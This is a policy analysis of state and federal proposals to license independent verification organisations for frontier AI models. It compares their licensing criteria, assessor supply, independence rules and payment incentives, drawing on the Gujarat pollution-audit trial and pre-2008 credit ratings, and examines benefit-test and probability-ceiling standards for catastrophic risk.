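The Attorney General had to decide whether a plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", after weighing the applicant's staff, the rigour of its methods and its independence from the AI industry. The Chamber of Commerce asked for objective criteria instead of such phrases. The bill defined independence least clearly, setting no threshold and listing no factors to consider. An organisation that got a tenth of its income from AI companies might have passed or failed, depending on who was Attorney General. The April 2025 amendments required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules, and the final law itself contains some.

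Another complaint was that the duty to designate "one or more" bodies appeared to require at least one designation even if every applicant was unfit. The three advocacy groups that raised it, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, also doubted that any organisation in the United States could meet the bill's requirements, "other than perhaps the sponsor", Fathom. If they were right on both points, the bill would have obliged the state to choose the organisation that promoted it.

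The April amendments did not address this problem, but the final law does, because it doesn't require the agency to designate anybody. The law also does not prevent a bill's sponsor from applying. A ban would probably be excessive, since people who have spent years on the design may well be among the best qualified to carry it out. But it would be reasonable to expect the agency to publish its reasons if it chose Fathom, which the law does not require for any applicant.

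Under the enacted law, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable measurements, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and remains independent of the company it assesses. These criteria mostly concern the organisation, but the FRONTIER Act adds a demanding one about results. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. No applicant could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, because an IVO can find a weakness and recommend a remedy, but only the developer can make the change and only the government can compel it. The Under Secretary would have to read the requirement more loosely, perhaps as a test of whether the IVO would notice a serious failure and report it in time, and the bill would be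 better if it stated the looser test.

Connecticut's law describes at length what an application must contain but sets no standard for approving one. This gives the commissioner wide discretion, which is tolerable in a pilot with places for five bodies but would be harder to defend in a permanent scheme.

The first version of SB 813 was the only one of the four to make bodies reapply at fixed intervals. A fixed term requires the body to show that its methods still work, which is valuable when models change every few months. Without one, officials have to notice that a body has fallen behind and then act against it. Connecticut's approvals end with its pilot, at most three and a half years after the pilot starts, unless legislators extend the pilot.

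### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day as SB 813, and the two are easy to confuse. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors will pay an annual fee, provide information for publication and display a registration number in their advertising. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

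*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the two laws together as creating a state licensing process for IVOs. This is misleading. Anyone who does covered audits must register, but the digest mentions no test of technical skill. Designation as an IVO is optional and involves a judgement about expertise. A registered firm could therefore advertise its registration number without the state ever having examined its methods, and customers may not realise that registration differs from designation.

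AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants and accounting firms from some of its reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions. Complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. This should make it easy for the big accounting firms to enter the market. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the new framework would help businesses see which assessors were available. She expects it to be a first step towards making more audits compulsory or expected.

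### How many organisations could qualify?

Legislators have had little more than general descriptions of the supply of AI assessors. Fathom estimated that there were a handful. The Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, citing a lack of standard procedures, professional rules and resources for complex audits. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, wrote that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. None of them supported these descriptions with a count of assessors or figures for the assessors' staff and budgets.

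All of these groups have reasons to describe the field as they do. Companies that oppose compulsory audits benefit if nobody seems able to perform them, and Fathom would have fewer rivals in a small field. But Anthropic, which supports compulsory assessment, also thinks the supply of evaluators has to grow. In June 2026 it proposed that governments publish standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and help fund new ones. Since both supporters and opponents of compulsory audits agree that few people can perform them, they are probably right.

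The shortage is likely to be worse for adequacy assessments than for compliance audits. An accounting firm that hires some AI specialists could carry out a compliance audit, but an adequacy assessment requires people who can attack the model themselves, and AI companies compete to employ them. California may therefore have many registered auditors in 2029 but very few credible candidates for designation. Illinois will require yearly audits and the FRONTIER Act would add more, so assessors may already be busy when the first IVOs start recruiting.

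### If only two or three qualify

In a voluntary scheme, a developer that cannot find an IVO goes without verification and any benefit it would have brought. The consequences could be more serious under the FRONTIER Act, where the duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This condition sensibly spares developers the duty while no IVO is available, but a single licensed IVO with room for one client would be enough to start the one-year period for every very large developer. Those that failed to retain an IVO in time would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the bill makes no exception for a developer that every IVO has turned away.

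Suppose the law covered five developers and only two IVOs had licences. Each developer would need a full assessment at least every six months, so each IVO would have to write about five a year. After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the IVO would have seven more to give an opinion on the response. The IVO would also have to report within a week if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If one IVO lost its licence, the other would have to take on twice as many clients or leave some developers without a verifier. Officials who knew this would hesitate to revoke a licence, even for poor work. Developers would find it hard to switch to another IVO, and the two IVOs could charge almost any price.

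Amuse on X (2026), a conservative opinion newsletter, compares this prospect to a hypothetical city in which only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. Only very large developers would have to retain an IVO, so the newsletter's concern for laboratories with a dozen engineers is misplaced with respect to IVOs. Its practical suggestions are better. Congress could require IVOs to publish their waiting times and give written reasons for adverse findings. It could also let developers take valid evidence from one IVO to another, so that changing verifiers would not mean repeating a year's work.

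The bill's sponsors foresaw a shortage of IVOs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry. This would provide the official count that has been missing. But the first report would be due a year after enactment, and the Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days, so the count would probably come too late to influence them.

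The bill would also let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. A small group expert only in biological risks could then contribute without having the staff to examine a developer's entire safety programme. This would help less if every IVO hired the same few specialists. Virginia's idea of licensing a body for particular risks would give such groups their own public standing, but a developer might then need several verifiers, and someone would have to check that together they covered everything.

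State laws could make the shortage worse if each state requires its own application. TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 813, cited Connecticut's pilot and a separate IVO proposal in Ohio in warning that developers would face conflicting standards. A small non-profit would also have to spend staff time on several applications. Connecticut's evaluation of its pilot, due by the end of 2028, must include recommendations on recognising other states' bodies where that would be useful.

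If a government makes verification compulsory while there are too few licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), it will be under pressure to approve weaker applicants, because that is the easiest way to end the shortage. It would be safer to make verification compulsory only when licensed IVOs can take on every developer the requirement covers, and to spend public money on training assessors in the meantime.

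## Board composition, funding and independence

The laws and bills on designated private bodies all call for independence, which can mean three things. Independence of governance depends on who sits on the board and runs the organisation. Financial independence depends on who pays the organisation and whether they can stop paying. Independence of judgement depends on whether anyone outside can change its conclusions. A body can be independent in one of these ways but not another. For example, an assessor with no AI executives on its board may still earn half its income from one developer, and a charity that takes no money from developers may have to let one edit its report in return for access to a model.

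### What the texts require

| | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, enacted | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Body audits its own board and civil society's role in its work | No rule on boards; IVO reports relevant changes in its governance policies | IVO audits its own personnel and leadership |
| Money | Body audits its own funding sources | IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but not fees that depend on the result | IVO discloses its funding sources and revenue; regulations supply the details |
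| Judgement | General independence from the AI industry | Assessed company may not control the IVO's conclusions | IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time |

SB 813 at first relied mainly on the bodies to examine themselves. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the April 2025 amendments would have required each body to report on its directors, donors and certification revenue. This was an improvement because outsiders can use such information to spot a conflict that the body has excused in itself. The FRONTIER Act combines disclosure with self-audits. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report would also assess how independent IVOs are from the AI industry and recommend changes. The office has no stake in the result, but its report would cover the market as a whole and might contain little about any one IVO.

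California's final law defines independence more narrowly than the first version did. The enacted text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, refers to an IVO's independence from "the party being assessed", not from the industry. An IVO could therefore accept a large donation from one developer and assess that developer's main rival. It would have no reason to please the rival but might have a reason to judge it harshly. The state agency could treat this as a conflict of interest under its general criteria, but the law doesn't mention it.

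The FRONTIER Act requires applicants to show independence from the whole AI industry, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an independent verification organisation (IVO) that loses it. Read strictly, this would exclude any organisation that depends on fees from AI developers, as most people expect IVOs to do. The regulations would have to specify which income from the industry is acceptable and how much.

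California's rule on fees bars a developer from making payment depend on a favourable report, but the developer can still pay the full fee for an unfavourable report and hire someone else the next year. The FRONTIER Act has a similar ban for compliance auditors, and it forbids an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other. The bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives does not extend either rule to IVOs, although they make the more difficult judgements. It leaves the matter to the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest regulations.

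The bill protects an IVO's judgement better than a compliance auditor's. The Under Secretary would receive an IVO's report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not quietly suppress an adverse one. A compliance auditor would give its report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish it and send officials a redacted copy. The IVO's responsible officer would also have to certify that the report omits nothing material, and the report would have to describe any limits on the IVO's access. A developer could still press an IVO to soften a draft, but both would have to keep the supporting materials for five years and show them to officials on request, so officials might discover heavy editing.

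An assessor also needs information that the developer has not filtered. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees the next month. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and it disputes that it discourages contact with evaluators. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an assessor less, and rules about boards and fees cannot make up for that.

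### Seats for industry and civil society

The first version of SB 813 set off a dispute over who should have a say inside an MRO. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that leaving out industry would produce "overly academic" standards that ignored how companies test and protect their products. The California Chamber of Commerce raised the same concern. TechNet preferred that the state build on established organisations such as the American National Standards Institute and ISO, whose technical committees industry already dominates.

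Others feared that the industry would have too much influence. Judiciary Committee staff noted that the bill set out no way for the Attorney General to monitor an MRO's independence beyond the MRO's own audits and reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology has since warned of capture, in which regulated companies come to control the regulator, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new rivals. The centre is also concerned that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Board members drawn only from AI companies and safety research might never ask about those harms.

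Fathom describes IVOs as made up of experts and "fully independent from industry". That rules out board seats for AI companies, but the experts are harder to separate from the industry. A commentary in Fortune (2026) that supports the FRONTIER Act concedes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies building the models. It expresses hope that independent verification will become a profession of its own. Until then, IVOs will hire many people who used to work for developers and may want to do so again. Rules on owning shares in clients and taking jobs with them would probably protect independence better than just banning industry directors.

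TechNet is right that a developer's engineers know things outsiders do not, such as whether a proposed safeguard would work for millions of users at once. But they can share that knowledge as advisers, without a vote on the board. A director helps set the budget and choose the chief executive, and may help decide whether to drop a difficult client. California's final law gives industry and AI safety experts an advisory role through the state's working groups. Consumer, labour and civil society groups appear only on a longer list of those the agency consults "as appropriate". In this respect, the changes to the bill benefited industry and removed the modest recognition that the first version gave civil society.

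### Why a paid assessor might be lenient

Critics of IVOs worry more about money than about boards. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers choose their assessor, pay it and can replace it.
2. Developers prefer assessments that are quick, cheap and favourable.
3. Assessors that compete for clients therefore gain from a reputation for leniency.
4. Developers' customers will not insist on strict assessors, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.
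5. Official penalties are too rare, too small or too late to outweigh the business that a strict assessor loses.

If all five hold, lenient assessors take clients from strict ones and standards fall. The Judiciary Committee's staff called this a "race to the bottom" and observed that the worst penalty an MRO risked, however serious its misconduct, was losing its designation.

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, made a version of the argument in an essay for AI Frontiers, which focuses on who chooses and pays IVOs and compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Keller Scholl, focuses more on customers and penalties. It argues that people who buy a building want it to meet strict fire rules because a fire could kill them, whereas some buyers of AI may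 regard minimal compliance as a sign that the developer has concentrated on useful features. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen, the accountants of the energy company Enron, but governments have since chosen not to destroy large accounting firms because so few remain.

Supporters reply that competition can raise standards. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop it held in Paris in February 2026, predicts a "race to the top" as IVOs compete to build better evaluations. This depends on whether developers, who pay the IVOs, want rigorous assessments. Developers would pay more for them if insurers, business customers or courts could recognise and reward them, as investors are supposed to reward a reliable financial audit. But panellists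 at the workshop said that industry demand for independent assurance was still weak and that investors were hesitant. Compulsory verification is meant to increase demand, but it could weaken demand for rigour, because a developer that can comply with the law by using any licensed IVO has less reason to pay extra for a good one.

Fathom also stresses that its model keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter in three separate organisations. This is better than having a developer assess its own work, but a separate organisation can still depend on the developer for its income. Fathom replies more persuasively that the government can revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". The FRONTIER Act adds a useful provision that lets an IVO keep its licence when a model turns out to be unsafe, if it can show that it reported the weakness, recommended an adequate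 remedy and was ignored. This would give an IVO a selfish reason to put bad news in writing, though whether that reason is strong enough depends on the sums involved.

### What an honest report might cost

Suppose an IVO has four clients. Each brings in $1 million of profit a year and would normally stay for five years, so each is worth $5 million and the licence is worth $20 million. (These figures are invented and ignore interest.) The IVO then finds a serious weakness in one client's safeguards. Reporting it would raise the chance that the client leaves by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $2 million, while keeping quiet would risk the $20 million licence.

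A body gains on average by staying silent whenever its chance of losing the licence is below 10% ($2 million divided by $20 million). At a 3% chance, silence saves $2 million at an expected cost of $600,000. The government could raise the chance to 10% by having someone repeat one assessment in five, if the repeat exposed a lenient report half the time and exposure always led to revocation.

| Change to the example | Expected loss from honesty | Value at risk from silence | Chance of losing the licence at which honesty breaks even |
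|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |
| The IVO has only one client | $2 million | $5 million | 40% |
| Revocation would come ten years later, and the IVO discounts future money at 10% a year | $2 million | $7.7 million | 26% |
| The client cannot leave | Nothing | $20 million | Any chance above zero |

California's ban on result-based fees changes none of these numbers, because an IVO's main financial risk from an unfavourable report is losing future contracts, not part of its current fee. The ban is still worth having, since a bonus for a favourable report would give the IVO another financial reason to be dishonest. The number of clients also matters a great deal. An IVO with many clients risks a lot by covering up for one of them, but there are so few frontier developers that most IVOs will have few clients, and losing one could threaten their survival.

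The example assumes that an IVO cares only about money. Most of today's evaluators are non-profits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI, and some would report the weakness however much revenue they lost. Over time, though, developers may take their business to less awkward assessors, leaving these evaluators with a smaller share of the market. The example also leaves out the effect on other clients. If they noticed the adverse report and began looking elsewhere, the IVO would lose more than $2 million by reporting honestly.

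### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on assessors' incentives comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, the most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit from a private firm they hired and paid. The system already had many of the safeguards people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

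These safeguards had not worked. Plants paid about $480 for an audit that would typically cost about $800 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors never took all the measurements. When Duflo and colleagues sent engineers to repeat the measurements at ordinary plants, they found that auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors favoured numbers slightly below the limit, presumably because such readings attracted little attention.

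The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, had their audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
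- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest auditors. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

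However, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 50% above it. This is a warning for voluntary AI schemes, because honest reports improved behaviour where they were likely to bring a penalty, and in California no penalty follows automatically from an IVO's adverse finding.

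Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but that evidence comes from comparing the two years, not from randomisation. The researchers also caution that the effects might fade over time if the engineers doing re-checks began to collude with auditors.

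In Gujarat, a second engineer could repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument, but two competent experts may honestly disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat's method therefore suits compliance audits and specific tests, such as whether a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests, better than it suits adequacy assessments. The nearest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks is in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The Act sets no minimum number of these assessments, though, and does not require a different IVO to do them. AI oversight also operates on a smaller scale than Gujarat's audits, where random assignment was easy because there were hundreds of plants and dozens of auditing firms.

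### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies look more like IVOs, because they sell expert judgements about risk. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. In Scholl's account, a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to a more compliant competitor. In January 2008, 12 companies in the world had the top AAA rating, as did 64,000 of these securities.

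In *Structured debt ratings*, Efing and Hau (2014) found that credit rating agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them more business. They compared ratings of asset-backed and mortgage-backed securities after allowing for many measures of credit risk and for differences between the issuing banks. Their earlier working paper reported that the favours were largest for securities backed by the worst loans, where an honest rating mattered most, and in the run-up to the financial crisis.

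Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. One found that within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged certain securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued ratings. The other found that an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. This research doesn't prove that conflicts of interest caused the crisis. The agencies also made mistaken assumptions about how likely loans were to default together, which an honest assessor can do too.

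Shopping around can mislead the public even if every assessor is honest. If five agencies form slightly different opinions of a security and the bank pays only for the most favourable, the published rating will be too high. A frontier developer could do the same by seeking preliminary views from several IVOs before retaining one. In 2008 New York's attorney general obtained an agreement that credit-rating agencies would be paid up front. The Under Secretary could write an equivalent rule for IVOs and require developers to disclose every IVO they had approached.

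Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence of ratings shopping and inflated ratings, but argues that critics are wrong to expect accurate ratings once issuers no longer choose and pay the agencies. Similarly, an IVO that cannot lose a client has no reason to assess it leniently, but may also have little reason to work hard. Gujarat's rules dealt with both problems by using random assignment to remove the reward for leniency, and re-checks and bonuses to reward accuracy.

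### Changing who chooses and who pays

**Random assignment** addresses the problem most directly, because it prevents developers from choosing a lenient assessor. Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs innovate. Gujarat's example suggests a partial answer, which is to let assessors compete on accuracy for bonuses or a larger share of future assignments. This works only where someone can measure accuracy. Random assignment would also achieve little with only two or three IVOs, particularly if only one understood biological weapons.

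Under a pooled levy, all developers would pay into one fund, which would then pay the assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run such a fund and both select and pay the assessors. Selection matters as much as payment, because a developer that could pick its own IVO could shop around for a lenient one. A small levy should raise enough money. Five developers that each met the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending threshold would together spend at least $16.7 billion on AI in an average year, and a levy of 0.1% would raise about $16.7 million. AVERI, a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage to promote independent audits, budgeted $13 million for 14 staff over two years. The levy could pay for two organisations of that size, with money left over for computing. Developers might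 lobby to keep the levy low, but none could withhold money from a particular IVO to punish it for a report.

Under a fixed term, a developer could still choose its IVO but would have to keep it for, say, three years. During that time the IVO could not lose the contract over an adverse report. The pressure to please the developer would return near the end of the term unless the law also barred renewal. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than one year where an auditor must first learn a client's business, as an IVO would with a frontier developer. Gujarat's experience shows that rotation alone is not enough. Its three-year limit did not produce honest reports, because auditors still needed other plants to hire them.

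Governments or charities could fund assessors through grants, so that assessors would not depend on developers' fees. But donors have interests of their own. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI's funders include Fathom, which hopes to become an IVO, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible, but some may own shares in companies that an audit could harm. Public grants avoid this problem, but a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed can cut the budget of an assessor that embarrasses them.

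For frontier developers, a levy combined with assigning each company an IVO for a fixed, non-renewable term looks best. The term would give the IVO time to understand the company, and the levy would protect its income after an adverse report. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay a registration fee that covers the cost of running the register, and a larger fee could also fund the assessments. It would be harder to change the clause requiring each very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which lets the company choose its own assessor.

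## The safety standard the bodies apply

An assessor's standard depends on whether the task is a compliance audit, an adequacy assessment or the certification of a particular model. Suppose a company's framework commits it to two days of testing before each release to see whether the model can help with biological weapons. A compliance auditor would check whether the company spent two days testing. An adequacy assessor would ask whether two days is long enough, and a certifier would ask what the model can do.

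Supporters of outside oversight often blur these tasks. The Transparency Coalition compares IVOs to the accountants who check a company's books, which is a good description of a compliance audit. The *Washington Examiner* article "The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate", by a member of Fathom, calls independent verification a crash test of the products, which is closer to certification.

| Text | What the assessor judges | Result |
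|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance | Yearly report on whether the developer "substantially complied" |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance | Yearly report of the same kind |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Compliance and adequacy | The yearly report, plus an IVO's assessment at least every six months |
| SB 813, March 2025 | The developer's care and the model's safety | Certificate |

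### Illinois's compliance audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement starts in January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the reason for it. The auditor must also examine the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. Auditors need relevant expertise but no state designation, so they are not independent verification organizations (IVOs).

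The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Akerman, a law firm, likens this to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison is limited because investors can sell their shares if they dislike a company's disclosures, while people who might die in an AI-assisted attack cannot opt out of the risk.

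Compliance audits make it harder for developers to break their promises, but they may also encourage developers to promise less. A company that promises to "respond appropriately to severe risks" gives its auditor almost nothing to check. The FRONTIER Act would limit this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. Its audit would be slightly narrower than Illinois's, because it would cover only the framework, while Illinois's auditor also checks related duties, such as publishing summaries of risk assessments when a new model comes out.

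### An adequacy assessment that is nearly a certificate

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would judge a very large developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks the developer finds. The IVO would not issue a certificate, but it would have to do much of the same work as a certifier. The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified failed that test. It could therefore hardly judge the company without also judging each of the company's most dangerous models.

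Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the MRO would have certified that the developer took enough care, but the legal defence depended on certification of the model. The two differ because a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model. The next amendments made clear that MROs would certify models. A June 2026 draft replaced certificates with two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and an "advanced" one that covered the adequacy of safeguards. Legislators removed both sets before they passed the bill.

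### How the texts define unacceptable risk

The bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

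- It gives assistance that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight or intervention, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property.

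Illinois's definition is almost identical, but its item on weapons covers "expert-level assistance" and omits cyber weapons. If a criminal used a model to write malware that did $2 billion of damage, the federal definition would probably cover it, but it might fall outside Illinois's, which covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control.

The federal bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as levels adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as the benchmark for IVO assessments.

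SB 813 at first set a very different standard, requiring developers to exercise "heightened care" and follow best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. It set no minimum number of victims, so it covered an injury to one person. The bill did not define heightened care, which presumably meant more than the ordinary care that negligence law requires. Best practices are easier to check, but they reflect what companies already do, and a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them. An MRO that only compared each developer with its rivals would have missed carelessness that they all shared.

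### Working through the benefit test

Suppose a hypothetical model will bring $20 billion of benefits over its lifetime but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. (American transport officials value preventing a death at about $13 million, so $1 trillion is equivalent to roughly 75,000 deaths.) The simplest way to apply the federal test is to multiply the harm by its probability and compare the result with the benefits. The model passes if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 50, where the expected harm equals the $20 billion of benefits. It would pass easily at 1 in 1,000, when the expected harm is $1 billion, and fail at 1 in 20, when it is $50 billion.

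Nobody can measure this probability well. No AI model has caused a disaster of this size, but about 150 similar models would have to be retired without ever causing one to show with 95% confidence that the chance per model was below 1 in 50. Tests can show how often a safeguard fails, but not how many people will try to defeat it or whether they could carry out the rest of an attack.

An IVO would therefore rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree. Suppose it consults two, who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. The ordinary average is 2.55%, so the expected harm is $25.5 billion and the model fails. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean when estimates are far apart. That is about 0.7%, so the expected harm is about $7 billion and the model passes. The bill does not specify a method, so the result could depend on a choice few people outside the IVO would notice.

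Estimates of the benefits raise similar problems. The bill refers to a model's anticipated benefits without specifying whether to subtract what people would have had anyway. If customers could get $18 billion of the $20 billion in benefits from an older, safer model, the new one adds only $2 billion and should fail the standard at any chance of the harm above 1 in 500. The developer will also know the most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

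Read literally, the IVO's test would also allow a model with $20 billion of benefits even if the model were certain to cause a $2 billion disaster. The Secretary of Commerce could probably still stop such a model under the bill's emergency powers.

A standard of care avoids this problem because it applies to individual precautions. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of the $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, reducing the expected harm by $500 million. A developer that left it out would look negligent, since a common test of negligence is whether the omitted precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Yet the model passes the benefit test with or without the safeguard. The bill would be stronger if it also required every safeguard that is clearly worth its cost.

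### Who benefits and who bears the risk

The federal definition depends on the size of the benefits and risks, not on how they are distributed. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with $1 trillion in harm. It passes the test because its benefits are 20 times its expected harm. But if people who never use the model would suffer 80% of the harm and receive 2% of the benefits, their expected harm would be $800 million, twice their $400 million share of the benefits.

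Governments often add up gains and losses in this way when they assess roads or pollution rules. Defenders point out that the winners could compensate the losers and that people who lose from one project may gain from the next. Neither argument works well for a disaster that kills tens of thousands of people. California's draft of June 2026 had a better formula, which would have required an advanced standard to consider whether the level of risk was appropriate given the severity and likelihood of harm and the "affected populations". Under that wording, an IVO could have asked whether a risk was fair to those exposed to it.

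### A fixed ceiling on probability

Nuclear and aviation regulators often start with a limit on the probability of an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Under American aviation guidance, any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems should have a probability of around one in a billion or less per flight hour, regardless of how profitable the route is.

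A legislature could set a similar ceiling for AI, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model would ever cause a $1 trillion disaster. The table applies this ceiling and the benefit test to the same model.

| Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Benefit test, with $20 billion of benefits | Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $50 million | Pass | Pass |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Pass | Fail |
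| 1 in 20 | $50 billion | Fail | Fail |

A ceiling on risk lets elected officials debate and set the limit in public, and it prevents a developer from justifying more danger by predicting more revenue. But it might block a model that would save many more lives than it endangered, so the law would need a procedure for exceptions. The law should also set lower ceilings for larger disasters, since a chance that might be tolerable for 60 deaths would be unacceptable for 60 million.

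But applying a ceiling still requires someone to estimate the probability. Aircraft engineers can test components thousands of times and combine the failure rates. Nuclear engineers have less data. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years in total, with one serious core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, which is too little experience to show whether the industry meets the benchmark. AI assessors have even less data, and attackers will look for whatever the tests missed. Even with a ceiling that settles how much risk is acceptable, IVOs could disagree about whether a model is under it.

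### Hard cases

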